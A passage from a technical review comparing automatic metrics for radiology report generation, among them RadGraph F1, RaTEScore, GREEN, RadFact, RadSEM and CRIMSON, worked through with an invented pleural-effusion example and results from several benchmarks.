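Candidate A has eight entities, and three of them ("pleural", "moderate" and the absent "pneumothorax") match the reference. Its simple and partial scores are 6/18, or 0.33. Its complete score is 4/18, or 0.22, because "moderate" modifies "fluid" in the candidate but "effusion" in the reference. Candidate B matches nine entities out of ten and scores 0.90 on all three versions. These figures are based on hand-marked entities, and the trained model might treat a term like "left-sided" differently, but the gap between the candidates is too large for that to matter.

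| Metric | Candidate A | Candidate B | "is present" | "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RadGraph F1, simple | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RadGraph F1, complete | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

RadGraph F1 detects when a report names the wrong side, which CheXbert F1 cannot, but it counts the error as only one mismatched entity in ten. It also brings back the problem with synonyms, because entities have to match word for word. The negation pair scores 1.0 and 0.5, so a report that denies the only abnormality still gets half credit for mentioning "pleural".

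Comparing relations can still miss errors about side. Suppose the reference is "Left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion." and the candidate is "Right pleural effusion. No left pleural effusion." The candidate is wrong about both sides of the chest. But in both reports "left" modifies "pleural", "right" modifies "pleural", one effusion is present at "pleural" and another is absent at "pleural". The lists are identical because they don't record which mention of "pleural" each relation refers to, so the candidate scores 1.0 even on the complete version. An extractor that linked each effusion directly to "left" or "right" would let the complete version detect the error.

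The extractor's errors also affect the score. Jain and colleagues' model identified relations with an F1 of 0.82 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.73 on reports from another hospital. Some of the error on the second set reflects how hard the task is, since two radiologists who marked up those same reports had an F1 of only 0.745 when compared with each other.

Delbrouck and colleagues warn that, because entity lists ignore grammar, a generator trained on entity overlap alone could learn to produce strings like "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis". They avoided this by giving BERTScore and entity overlap equal weight in the training reward. Even so, their best model almost never expressed uncertainty, and its reports didn't do so for any of the observations that the radiologists had marked as uncertain.

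### Matching entities by similarity

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines entity extraction with BERTScore's tolerance for synonyms. Its extractor was trained on reports covering nine types of imaging and more than twenty body regions, so it is not limited to chest X-rays. It sorts entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality and non-disease. The "non" types are for findings the report rules out, so "no pleural effusion" contains a non-abnormality.

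A second model converts each entity's name into an embedding. For each entity in one report, RaTEScore finds the entity in the other with the most similar name. If their types differ, it multiplies the similarity by a penalty $p$:

$$\text{sim}(e, \hat{e}) = \begin{cases} \cos(f, \hat{f}) & \text{if the types match} \\ p\,\cos(f, \hat{f}) & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ and $\hat{f}$ are the embeddings of the two names. The metric then takes a weighted average over all the entities in the candidate,

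$$S = \frac{\sum_j W_j \,\text{sim}(e_j^*, \hat{e}_j)}{\sum_j W_j}$$

where $e_j^*$ is the best match for $\hat{e}_j$ and $W_j$ depends on the types of the two. It repeats the calculation with the reports swapped and takes the harmonic mean. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ and the weights by fitting them to radiologists' ratings. They wanted a mismatch between two abnormalities to matter more than one between two normal findings.

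If the extractor treats "pleural effusion" as a single entity, "pleural effusion not present" scores $p$, because the names are identical but the types differ. How well RaTEScore handles negation therefore depends heavily on the fitted value of $p$.

Zhao and colleagues tested metrics on synonyms and negation together. They had the language model Mixtral 8x7B rewrite each of 847 reports twice, once using synonyms that kept the meaning and once reversing the meaning. A good metric should score the synonymous version higher. The table shows how often each metric did so.

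| Metric | Synonymous version scored higher |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 11.7% |
| BLEU | 11.9% |
| BERTScore | 14.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 46.3% |
| CheXbert | 66.6% |
| RaTEScore | 67.0% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the word-overlap metrics did far worse than chance. This is expected, because reversing a sentence may only take adding or deleting "no", while rewriting it with synonyms changes many words. BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues designed to recognise paraphrases, did hardly better. RaTEScore did best, but it failed on a third of the reports and barely beat CheXbert. Mixtral may have caused some of the failures, since a language model asked for the opposite of a long report can easily leave parts unchanged.

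The metric is still weak at distinguishing left from right because none of the five types is for side or severity. A word like "left" can probably affect the score only as part of an entity's name or as an anatomy term, and in either case its embedding is likely to be close to that of "right". Candidate B, which repeats all the other terms exactly, would therefore almost certainly still beat A.

### Combining the metrics

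Since each metric misses different things, Yu and colleagues, who also collected the ReXVal annotations, tried combining several. Their RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality) predicts how many errors radiologists would find in a report, so lower is better. *Libra* (2024) describes the original version as a linear regression on BLEU and RadGraph F1. A later version, RadCliQ-v1, adds BERTScore and CheXbert vector similarity, which compares the numerical output of CheXbert for the two reports. As *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the metric first standardises its inputs and then combines them linearly:

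$$\text{RadCliQ} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, \frac{m_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is the score on metric $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation used to put it on a common scale. The regression fits the weights $\beta_k$ to best predict the radiologists' error counts. ReXrank publishes the reciprocal of a model's average RadCliQ-v1 so that higher is better, as in its other columns.

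A combined metric can make up for a weakness that only some of its inputs have. For example, RadGraph F1 can separate the negation pair, although BLEU cannot. But a combined metric cannot correct an error that all of its inputs share. BLEU and RadGraph F1 score candidate B clearly higher than candidate A, BERTScore very likely does too, and the CheXbert labels are the same for both. RadCliQ will therefore predict fewer errors for B under any weights that treat a higher input as a better report. The combined score is also harder to interpret than its parts.

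### Use in 2026

Label and entity metrics are still in regular use. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), from November, describes a generator whose training reward includes CheXbert F1 and the average of the three versions of RadGraph F1. *RadSight* (2026) rejects BLEU and ROUGE because they handle negation and synonyms poorly, and reports label F1 and RaTEScore instead. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, still reports the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L, along with BERTScore, CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN. It does not report BLEU separately, but BLEU is one of the inputs to RadCliQ.

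These metrics are still worth reporting because they are fast enough to run on every report in a large test set, and the same software always gives the same score to the same two texts. They also allow comparison with older results. If a paper from 2020 published BLEU and CheXbert F1 but not the reports themselves, researchers would have to run its model again to score it with a newer metric. The examples in this section were also chosen to be difficult for these metrics. Few generators produce a perfect copy of the reference with one word changed to its opposite, and a model that gets more findings right will often share more words and entities with the radiologist's report.

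However, scores can be compared with past work only if everyone calculates the metric in the same way, and often they don't. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that studies differ in which labeller they use, whether they use all 14 labels or the five most common, and how they average. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models. Delbrouck and colleagues' best model had a CheXbert F1 of 62.2% on five labels and 56.0% on all 14. Its RadGraph F1 was 37.1%, 34.7% and 23.5% on the simple, partial and complete versions of the metric.

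*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes another version of RadGraph F1, which averages separate F1 scores for entities and relations. With this version, candidate A would score 0.17 and candidate B would score 0.87.

BERTScore has a similar problem because its raw values tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest an optional rescaling that subtracts the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and divides by $1 - b$. If $b$ were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Xu and colleagues found that earlier studies differed in whether they rescaled, which language model they used, and how many of its layers they used. Partly for this reason, they released a shared implementation of most of these metrics.

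Shared code makes scores comparable but doesn't make the metrics measure what they leave out, so some researchers add a human check. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* describes an evaluation of a report generator on 3,000 chest X-rays using RadGraph F1, CheXbert vector similarity and other measures. A radiologist also read a random sample of 100 cases, looking for implausible statements, poor language and findings reported on the wrong side.

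## How language models compare what two reports say

A language model can judge whether two whole statements, such as "left-sided pleural fluid, moderate" and "moderate left pleural effusion", make the same claim. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge model*. Metrics differ in the task they give the judge model and in how they turn its output into a score, and either choice can change which of two reports scores higher.

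### Same topic or same claim

"Effusion" and "no effusion" are about the same finding, but they can't both be true of the same patient at the same time. *RadSEM* calls this the difference between semantic relatedness and clinical compatibility. It gives a workable definition of semantic understanding, which a metric has to the extent that it scores two statements by whether they can both be true of the same patient rather than whether they share a topic.

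*RadSEM* matches two compatible statements only if they describe the same finding or one is a more specific version of the other, as "left upper-lobe nodule" is of "left lung nodule". Compatibility alone is not enough because statements about different findings can both be true. "Left effusion" is compatible with "enlarged heart", and also with "right effusion", since many patients have fluid on both sides.

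A report can support a statement, contradict it or not address it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a metric on these three outcomes in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, using a model called Jev that returns a probability for each. In their constructed example, the reference report "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." supports "no pneumothorax", contradicts "no pleural effusion" and does not address "enlarged heart".

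Candidate B, which puts the effusion on the right, shows why the third outcome matters. The reference in the invented case doesn't state that the right side is clear, so read literally it doesn't contradict a right effusion, though it doesn't support one either. A metric that penalised only contradictions would not penalise candidate B for the right effusion.

### GREEN: listing errors

GREEN gives the judge both reports at once. The prompt lists the six kinds of error from ReXVal and requests an explanation, a count of significant and insignificant errors of each kind, and a list of matched findings. A short program then extracts the counts and calculates

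$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

Insignificant errors do not affect the score. The judge is a fairly small model that Ostmeier and colleagues trained to imitate OpenAI's GPT-4, using GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Some of the candidate reports in those pairs came from a report generator, and others were reference reports with sentences removed or details changed.

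Candidate A has three matched findings. If the judge labels the missing spine finding insignificant, A scores 3/3, or 1.0. Candidate B also has three matched findings but one significant error, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. This ranks the candidates correctly, but the result depends on decisions the prompt leaves to the judge. If the judge labeled the spine finding significant, A would also score 0.75. If it recorded B's mistake as two errors, a missed left effusion and a false right one, B would score 3/5, or 0.6.

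Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge some randomness in how GREEN counts errors. GREEN seems to be weak at counting wrong locations, the kind of error in candidate B. Its count differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, while no individual radiologist's count differed by more than 0.16.

GPT-4's analyses were sometimes incomplete. In a published training example, the reference report describes "faint infiltrates in the upper middle right field" and the candidate report describes "subpleural infiltrates in the upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 listed the change from "middle" to "dorsal" but omitted the change from "faint" to "subpleural". It also counted "no other notable findings" as a matched finding, which raises the score.

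### RadFact: checking each phrase in both directions

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, proposed a metric called RadFact that has no list of error types. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits each report into phrases that contain at most one finding.
2. For each phrase in the candidate, the judge decides whether the reference *entails* it, meaning that the phrase must be true if the reference is. The judge lists its evidence before giving a verdict, which Bannur and colleagues found improved its performance.
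3. The judge does the same for each phrase in the reference, using the candidate as evidence.

*Logical precision* is the share of candidate phrases that the reference entails, and it falls when the candidate makes unsupported claims. *Logical recall* is the share of reference phrases that the candidate entails, and it falls when the candidate omits something in the reference.

Entailment is stricter than compatibility and can hold in only one direction. "Persistent consolidation in the left lung base" entails "left basilar consolidation", but the second phrase does not entail the first because it does not indicate that the consolidation was there before. A correct but vague candidate report therefore loses recall but not precision.

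The reference supports all three of candidate A's phrases, and A supports three of the reference's four, so A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Candidate B scores 0.75 on both because it reports a right effusion where the reference reports a left one, which leaves one phrase in each report unsupported.

A report generator can improve much more in word overlap with radiologists' reports than in factual accuracy as measured by RadFact. Bannur and colleagues compared their generator, MAIRA-2, with its predecessor on MIMIC-CXR. The word-overlap score BLEU-4 rose from 14.2 to 23.1, an increase of more than 60%. RadFact's logical precision rose only from 48.3% to 52.9%, and its recall from 47.2% to 48.2%.

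The judge was right in 92.0% of decisions with the open model Llama 3 and in 93.2% with GPT-4. A report needs six or seven decisions on average, so if mistakes are independent, a judge with 92% accuracy gets every decision right for only 56% to 61% of reports. This matters more for individual reports than for average scores.

### RadSEM: forbidding contradictory matches

*RadSEM* uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite the Findings section of each report as a list of short statements, each with one body site and one normal or abnormal finding. The rewriting removes comparisons with earlier images, so the metric can't detect invented or omitted comparisons, which are two of the six kinds of error.

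GPT-5 then pairs statements from the two lists. It is not allowed to pair statements that can't both be true, so "effusion" and "no effusion" stay unmatched and receive no credit. In RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues also penalise the contradiction, but they match the two statements because they concern the same thing, then record the disagreement as one error.

Each accepted pair in *RadSEM* has a weight of up to 1. Fixed code multiplies the weight by 1/3 for each part–whole difference, as between a lung and one of its lobes. It also multiplies by 0.75 if the statements share only some details of an abnormality, such as its size, and by 0.5 if they share none. A statement can earn at most one unit of credit, however many partners it has. If $M$ is the total credit and $U_{\text{ref}}$ and $U_{\text{cand}}$ are the numbers of unmatched statements, then

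$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + U_{\text{ref}} + U_{\text{cand}}}$$

The code calculates this separately for abnormal and normal statements and combines the results:

$$\text{RadSEM} = 0.9\,F_1^{\text{abnormal}} + 0.1\,F_1^{\text{normal}}$$

If the reports contain only one of the two classes, that class gets all the weight. A class with no unmatched statements scores 1, minus a small deduction for any partial matches.

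In one published example, the reference report for a chest X-ray contains six abnormal and 15 normal statements. The candidate report wrongly describes two of the abnormalities, a curved spine and a prominent aorta, as normal. Four abnormal statements match and two don't, which gives a score of 8/10, or 0.8. All 15 normal statements match, but the candidate has two extra normal statements, which gives 30/32, or 0.938. The final score is 0.814.

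In the invented case, candidate A matches two of the reference's three abnormal statements and has no extra ones, so its abnormal F1 is 4/5 and its score is 0.82. Candidate B also matches two but has one extra abnormal statement, so its abnormal F1 is 4/6 and its score is 0.70.

### ReportQA: answering questions from the report

For each dataset, radiologists help Shi and colleagues to build a tree of findings and diagnoses, and another of 15 attributes such as location, severity and certainty. A language model maps the reference onto these trees, and templates turn the result into multiple-choice questions of three types:

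- *Base* questions are about a specific finding and its attributes.
- *Hierarchical* questions are about a broader category, so a candidate that mentions "brain atrophy" gets some credit when the reference has "diffuse brain atrophy".
- *Negative* questions are about whether the patient has a finding that is absent from the reference.

Shi and colleagues discard questions that the judge answers correctly without a report and questions that it often gets wrong when given the reference report. This leaves nearly 100 questions per report. The judge then answers these using only the candidate report, with "insufficient information" as one of the options.

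The positive score, $S_{\text{pos}}$, is the share of base and hierarchical questions that the judge answers correctly. If it gets the presence of a finding wrong, all the questions about that finding count as wrong. For negative questions, the metric uses the false positive rate (FPR), the share for which the judge answers that an absent finding is present:

$$S_{\text{neg}} = e^{-\lambda\,\text{FPR}} \qquad \text{QAScore} = \frac{2\,S_{\text{pos}}\,S_{\text{neg}}}{S_{\text{pos}} + S_{\text{neg}}}$$

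The negative score uses an exponential because most negative questions are easy. A candidate report that invents two diseases across 50 negative questions still gets 96% of them right. With $\lambda$ set to 10, for example, its negative score would be 0.67.

Suppose the invented reference leads to seven positive questions: three about the effusion (presence, side and size), two about the heart (presence and severity) and two about the spine (presence and location). Candidate A gets both spine questions wrong and scores 5/7. Candidate B gets only the side of the effusion wrong and scores 6/7. Neither adds a new disease, so both have a negative score of 1. QAScore is 0.83 for A and 0.92 for B, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

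The scores depend on which findings the tree includes. If it had no entry for degenerative changes of the spine, there would be no questions about them, and A would score 1.0 and B 0.89.

The quality of the answers also depends on which model is the judge. When Shi and colleagues gave judges the reference itself, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored only about 0.7, while models with 4 and 9 billion scored above 0.95.

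| Metric | Candidate A | Candidate B | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 1.00 | 0.75 | The missing spine finding is insignificant |
| RadFact (F1 of precision and recall) | 0.86 | 0.75 | The reference does not entail a right effusion |
| RadSEM | 0.82 | 0.70 | Left and right effusions do not match |
| QAScore | 0.83 | 0.92 | Seven positive questions, two about the spine |

All four metrics should deal correctly with the simple negation that defeated BLEU, giving 1 to the correct statement and 0 to its opposite.

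Three of the four also rank A above B, but only GREEN does so because B's error is more serious. RadFact and *RadSEM* penalise B's wrong side twice, as an unsupported claim and as an omission, and A's missing spine finding once. If A had left out a second minor finding, its RadFact F1 would have been 0.67, below B's.

### Testing the judge with deliberate errors

The scores above assume that the judge makes no mistakes. One way to test this is to change reports in known ways and see whether the score responds. *RadSEM* does so with real reports from a hospital's CT, MRI and X-ray examinations. Its developers sampled 3,000 and kept the 2,448 that had at least three abnormal statements and one normal one. From each report they made five versions:

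1. The wording changes but the meaning does not.
2. One abnormal statement becomes normal.
3. Two abnormal statements become normal.
4. All abnormal statements become normal.
5. Every statement is reversed, so normal findings become abnormal and abnormal ones become normal.

GPT-5 turned each edited list back into fluent text. Each metric then scored all 12,240 versions against the original reports. A good metric should give a lower score at each step.

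| Metric | Kendall's τ with the intended order | Reports with all five versions in order |
|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 0.957 | 81.9% |
| RaTEScore | 0.597 | 22.4% |
| BLEU-1 | 0.555 | 7.7% |
| GREEN | 0.525 | 5.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 2.5% |

BLEU-1 scored the fifth version above the fourth in 65% of reports. The fifth may share more words with the reference because it includes abnormal findings, though the wrong ones, while the fourth no longer mentions the abnormalities. GREEN scored the first version above the second in only 54% of reports. Ties counted as failures, and GREEN is prone to ties because it calculates its score from a few whole numbers. Ostmeier and colleagues had also trained GREEN mostly on chest X-ray reports.

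The test favours *RadSEM* in a more basic way, because the metric's developers made the errors by editing the same kind of short statement that it compares. If GPT-5 rewrites and matches every statement correctly, the scoring formula guarantees the right order, because each step leaves more statements unmatched. So the result mainly shows that GPT-5 usually rewrote and matched the statements well. But GPT-5 also wrote the test reports, and may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a radiologist's or another model's. Radiologists did not systematically check the intermediate steps.

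A second test used the synonym and antonym rewrites that Zhao and colleagues had made with Mixtral to test RaTEScore. *RadSEM* excluded faulty rewrites and text that wasn't about findings, which left 599 of the 847 cases. Its metric scored the synonymous version higher than the antonymous one in 597 of them, GREEN in 587 and RaTEScore in 374.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Zhao and colleagues reported that BLEU was right in 11.9% of the 847 cases, or about 101. *RadSEM* reports that every version of BLEU was right in at least 293 of the 599 cases that remained. Both results can't be true if the same texts were scored in the same way, so it is safer to compare metrics within each paper than between the two.

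Deliberate errors are useful because the right answer is known and only one thing changes at a time. If a metric can't distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion" in such a test, there is little reason to trust it on real drafts. Passing is weaker evidence of how the metric will perform on real drafts, since the test covers only the errors its designers thought of. The five versions in the *RadSEM* test swap normal and abnormal findings but never move an effusion from left to right, so the test doesn't show whether the metric would detect candidate B's error.

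Artificial errors may also differ from real ones in importance. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant. Radiologists who read the reports without knowing what the model had changed rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant.

Huang and colleagues tested the same judge, Jev, on sentences with inserted errors and on whole reports from real generators. Its AUROC was 0.977 for false negations and 0.984 for changed locations, which means that it would rate an altered sentence as less well supported than an unaltered one about 98% of the time. On whole reports, its scores agreed only moderately with radiologists' error counts, with a τ of 0.573 on one dataset and 0.398 on another. Scoring a whole report requires recognising wrong sentences, but also splitting the report up, noticing omissions and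 counting errors as a radiologist would.

### Hedged statements

"Possible pneumonia" partly expresses the radiologist's confidence. It is compatible with the patient having or not having pneumonia, so the compatibility test doesn't settle whether it matches "pneumonia". The difference can affect care, since a doctor might start antibiotics for definite pneumonia but order another test for possible pneumonia.

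RadFact avoids the problem by removing much of the hedged content. Its instructions for splitting a report tell the model to leave out speculation and interpretation, so a sentence about opacities that "may indicate diffuse bronchopneumonia" becomes one about opacities alone. Bannur and colleagues found that this removed over 96% of the mentions of pneumonia in a set of MIMIC-CXR reports. They used the same instructions to prepare training data for a generator that marks each finding on the image. The rule makes sense for that purpose, but in a metric it can hide serious errors. "Opacity suggesting pneumonia" and "opacity suggesting cancer" should both become "opacity", so RadFact would not penalize a candidate report that confused the two.

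RadSEM treats uncertainty as a detail of the finding. If the reference has only "possible pneumonia" and the candidate has only "pneumonia", the pair gets at least half weight, and because nothing is unmatched, the final score is at least 0.875. ReportQA has four grades of certainty, from "definite" to "unlikely", but a wrong grade normally loses credit on only one question. RadMatch is the strictest for critical findings. If the reference states one firmly and the candidate hedges at all, it counts the match as incorrect.

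### Several findings in one sentence

Radiologists often put several findings in one sentence, and how a metric divides them can change the score. Suppose the reference is "bilateral pleural effusions" and the candidate is "left pleural effusion". In RadFact, precision is 1 because the reference supports the candidate's phrase, and recall is 0 because a left effusion alone does not entail effusions on both sides. If the radiologist had described the same patient as having "left pleural effusion, right pleural effusion", the same candidate would have had a recall of 0.5.

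*RadSEM* reduces this problem by always splitting statements about paired organs into left and right. Either version of the reference then becomes two statements, and the candidate matches one of them. This rule also splits "no pneumothorax" into two statements, but statements of normal findings have little weight when the reports also contain abnormal ones.

RadFact gives every phrase equal weight, so lists of normal findings can have a large effect on the score. For example, it splits "No consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax" into three phrases. If a generated report gets all three right but misses a lung mass, the correct phrases will offset much of the error.

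Two reports may divide the same content into different statements, so *RadSEM* and RadMatch let one statement match several. In a variant of *RadSEM* that allowed each candidate statement only one match, the share of reports with all five versions in order fell from 81.9% to 67.2%. The variant also counted unmatched statements differently, so the matching rule may not explain the whole drop.

### Silence about a finding

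When a report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, the radiologist may have looked and found none, or may not have considered it worth writing down. A metric has to use one interpretation or the other. For example, the reference might contain only "moderate left pleural effusion", while the candidate adds "no pneumothorax", which is probably true.

RadFact gives the candidate a precision of 0.5 because it counts a phrase as unsupported whether the reference contradicts it or doesn't address it. RadSEM gives it 0.9 because the extra statement is normal. RadMatch records no error because it treats findings the reference doesn't mention as absent, so an extra finding is an error only if it is abnormal. QAScore is 1.0 because every question about the effusion can be answered correctly from the candidate, which contains no invented findings.

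GREEN's result is harder to predict because its prompt contains conflicting instructions. The judge must "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", but two of the six categories are for findings that appear in only one.

Metrics also differ in how they treat a finding that the candidate never mentions. In the earlier example of a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lungs, the reference rules out a clot. If ReportQA includes a negative question about the clot, a candidate that never mentions it passes, as does one that rules it out, because only a false "present" counts as an error. RadFact would lower the candidate's recall by one phrase, the same as for any other omission. RadMatch ignores the omission of routine normal findings, but it uses the reason for the scan, when that is available, to determine which ones are routine. It would therefore count the missing "no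 pulmonary embolism" as a critical error.

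## Telling errors that matter from harmless differences

A metric can detect every difference between each candidate report and the reference and still rank the candidates wrongly, because one dangerous error can matter more than several trivial ones. If the reference in the invented case had also mentioned an old, healed rib fracture and candidate A had omitted it, A would have two errors and candidate B would have one. A metric that only counts errors would then rank B higher, even though B puts the effusion on the wrong side.

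A metric should consider both what a report says and how its errors could affect care, because a radiologist comparing two drafts would consider both, even though these could be seen as separate tasks. Any single score has to add errors up, and weighting them equally is itself a judgment about consequences, since it implies that an error about a healed rib matters as much as an error about which side an effusion is on. The only way to avoid weights is to list the errors without a total, but such a list can't be used to rank or train models.

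GREEN partly separates errors that matter from harmless differences by ignoring errors that its judge model classifies as insignificant. However, its prompt, reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), never defines "clinically significant". The prompt includes only the two reports, so the patient's age and the reason for the scan are missing unless a report mentions them.

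### How CRIMSON weighs errors

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) presents a metric for chest X-ray reports that uses a finer scale and more context. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, it extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and puts each into one of four classes, which the team defined with help from chest radiologists.

| Class | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs |
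| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion, lung nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | An extra rib in the neck, a correctly positioned tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative changes of the spine |

The judge also gets the patient's age and the reason for the scan when these are available. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old and gets a weight of 0, but in a 25-year-old it may need investigation and could get a weight of 0.5.

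The judge then compares the two lists. A missing finding earns no credit, and a false finding subtracts its own weight. A finding that appears in both reports earns credit, but can lose some of it through errors in eight kinds of attribute, such as side, severity and certainty. Each attribute error adds a penalty of 0.5 if it could change the patient's management, and no penalty otherwise. Naming the wrong lung is always significant, while writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is negligible. A measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones.

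If a matched finding has weight $w_i$ and its attribute penalties add up to $E_i$, the total credit is

$$C = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}$$

The score subtracts the weight of the false findings, $E_{\text{false}}$, and divides by the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference, $W_{\text{ref}}$:

$$S = \frac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}}$$

In the invented case, the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and the spine 0, as in the table. Baharoon and colleagues don't list mild cardiomegaly, so we assume a weight of 0.25. The reference has a total weight of 0.75. Candidate A describes the effusion and the heart correctly and loses no credit for omitting the spine. Candidate B puts the effusion on the wrong side, which halves its credit for the effusion.

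$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5 + 0.25}{0.75} = 1.0 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} + 0.25}{0.75} = \frac{0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

This order is right, and CRIMSON, unlike RadFact or RadSEM, produces it because B's error is more serious. A could omit any number of benign findings and still score 1.0.

The size of the penalty for B is harder to defend. A third draft that described the effusion perfectly but left out the mildly enlarged heart would also score 0.67, so CRIMSON penalizes that omission exactly as much as the wrong side. Relative to a finding's weight, the formula penalizes a wrong side even less when the finding is urgent. If the reference contains only a left tension pneumothorax and the candidate puts it on the right, the candidate keeps 1/1.5 of the credit and scores 0.67, even though doctors treat a tension pneumothorax by putting a needle into the affected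 side, often within minutes.

Baharoon and colleagues argue that a draft with the right finding but a wrong detail deserves partial credit because it still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That makes sense if a radiologist checks every draft against the image. It would be a poor rule for reports that reach the treating doctor unchecked, because placing a pneumothorax on the wrong side may do more harm than omitting it.

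### Scores below zero

When false findings outweigh the credit, CRIMSON replaces $S$ with

$$-\frac{A}{1 + A}, \quad \text{where } A = E_{\text{false}} - C$$

This keeps the score above -1 no matter how many false findings a generator reports. In the hypothetical case, a draft that reported only a false tension pneumothorax would earn no credit, so $A$ would be 1 and the score would be -0.5.

A normal template scores zero when the patient has some abnormality with a positive weight. A negative score therefore suggests that a radiologist would need more effort to correct the draft than to fill in the template. BLEU and GREEN scores lack this practical meaning.

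When the reference has no abnormal findings with a positive weight, a draft that also reports nothing of importance scores 1, and a single false finding from the "not actionable" class lowers that to -0.2. The same false finding lowers the score by only 0.25 when the draft correctly reports the reference's one urgent finding. In a test set of mostly healthy patients, average scores will therefore depend heavily on how often a generator adds minor findings that aren't there.

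All of this depends on the judge putting findings in the right class. When GPT-5.2, the judge, and a radiologist both found an error, they assigned it the same class in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on which of three radiologists was used for comparison. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes, but even a one-class difference doubles or halves an error's weight in the upper part of the scale, and at the bottom it determines whether the error counts at all.

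### RadJudge

Baharoon and colleagues also built RadJudge, a test with 30 cases, three in each of ten categories. Each case compares several candidate reports. Three chest radiologists reviewed the cases independently and had to agree on the correct order. A metric passes if it ranks the candidates in that order, or if its scores differ by no more than 0.01 when the radiologists consider the candidates equivalent.

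CRIMSON passed all 30 cases and GREEN passed 10. CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ passed eight each, BERTScore six, RadGraph five, BLEU four and ROUGE-L two. GREEN passed all three cases about location but none about false findings, patient context, normal findings or the relative importance of errors.

CRIMSON's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people designed the metric and the test, and several test categories correspond to the metric's features. One category tests the use of patient context, and every other metric scored zero on it, unsurprisingly, since they only compare two texts. Another requires a metric not to reward normal findings, which CRIMSON removes before scoring. The radiologists' agreement on the right answers is good evidence that the cases are clinically sensible, but it doesn't show that they are typical of the errors in real drafts. With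 three cases per category, it is also hard to tell whether a low score is due to a weak metric or to chance.

### Pairs of reports with one change

Li and colleagues ran a larger test, ReEvalMed, with 400 pairs of reports. They created the pairs by having the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite real chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as location, size or negation. The change is clinically significant in 200 pairs and harmless in the other 200. For example, changing a "mildly enlarged" heart to "severely enlarged" is significant, while changing "severe cardiomegaly" to "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly" is harmless. Experienced clinicians checked every pair.

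A metric's *discriminative score* is its average over the significant pairs, so lower is better. Its *robustness score* is its average over the harmless pairs, so higher is better. A good metric should have a wide gap between the two.

| Metric (scores out of 100) | Significant errors | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
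| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

Four of these six metrics gave higher scores to the reports with dangerous errors than to those with harmless differences. GREEN's two averages are almost identical, so on this test its score is practically no help in telling whether a difference matters, although its formula is supposed to ignore harmless ones. Results vary by type of change. When the rewritten report misstated a location, GREEN averaged 67 for significant errors and 78 for harmless ones, which is the right order. For misstated severity, it averaged 74 and 60, which is the wrong order. Each of these averages covers only ten pairs.

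Part of the result comes from how Li and colleagues built the pairs. They kept plenty of surrounding text in the significant pairs and often removed it from the harmless ones, so that a metric couldn't score well just by measuring overall similarity. This is fair, but it also affects GREEN, because matched findings dilute the effect of an error on its score. A long report with three matched findings and one real significant error scores 0.75. If a harmless pair consists of one sentence and the judge wrongly classifies the change as significant, the score can drop to zero. GREEN could therefore classify most individual differences correctly and still give the two kinds of pair similar average scores. A test with equal amounts of text in both kinds would show how much of the problem comes from the judge and how much from the formula.

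Some of the labels are also debatable. Li and colleagues class a change from "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, but a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics might disagree.

### Scores that should keep falling

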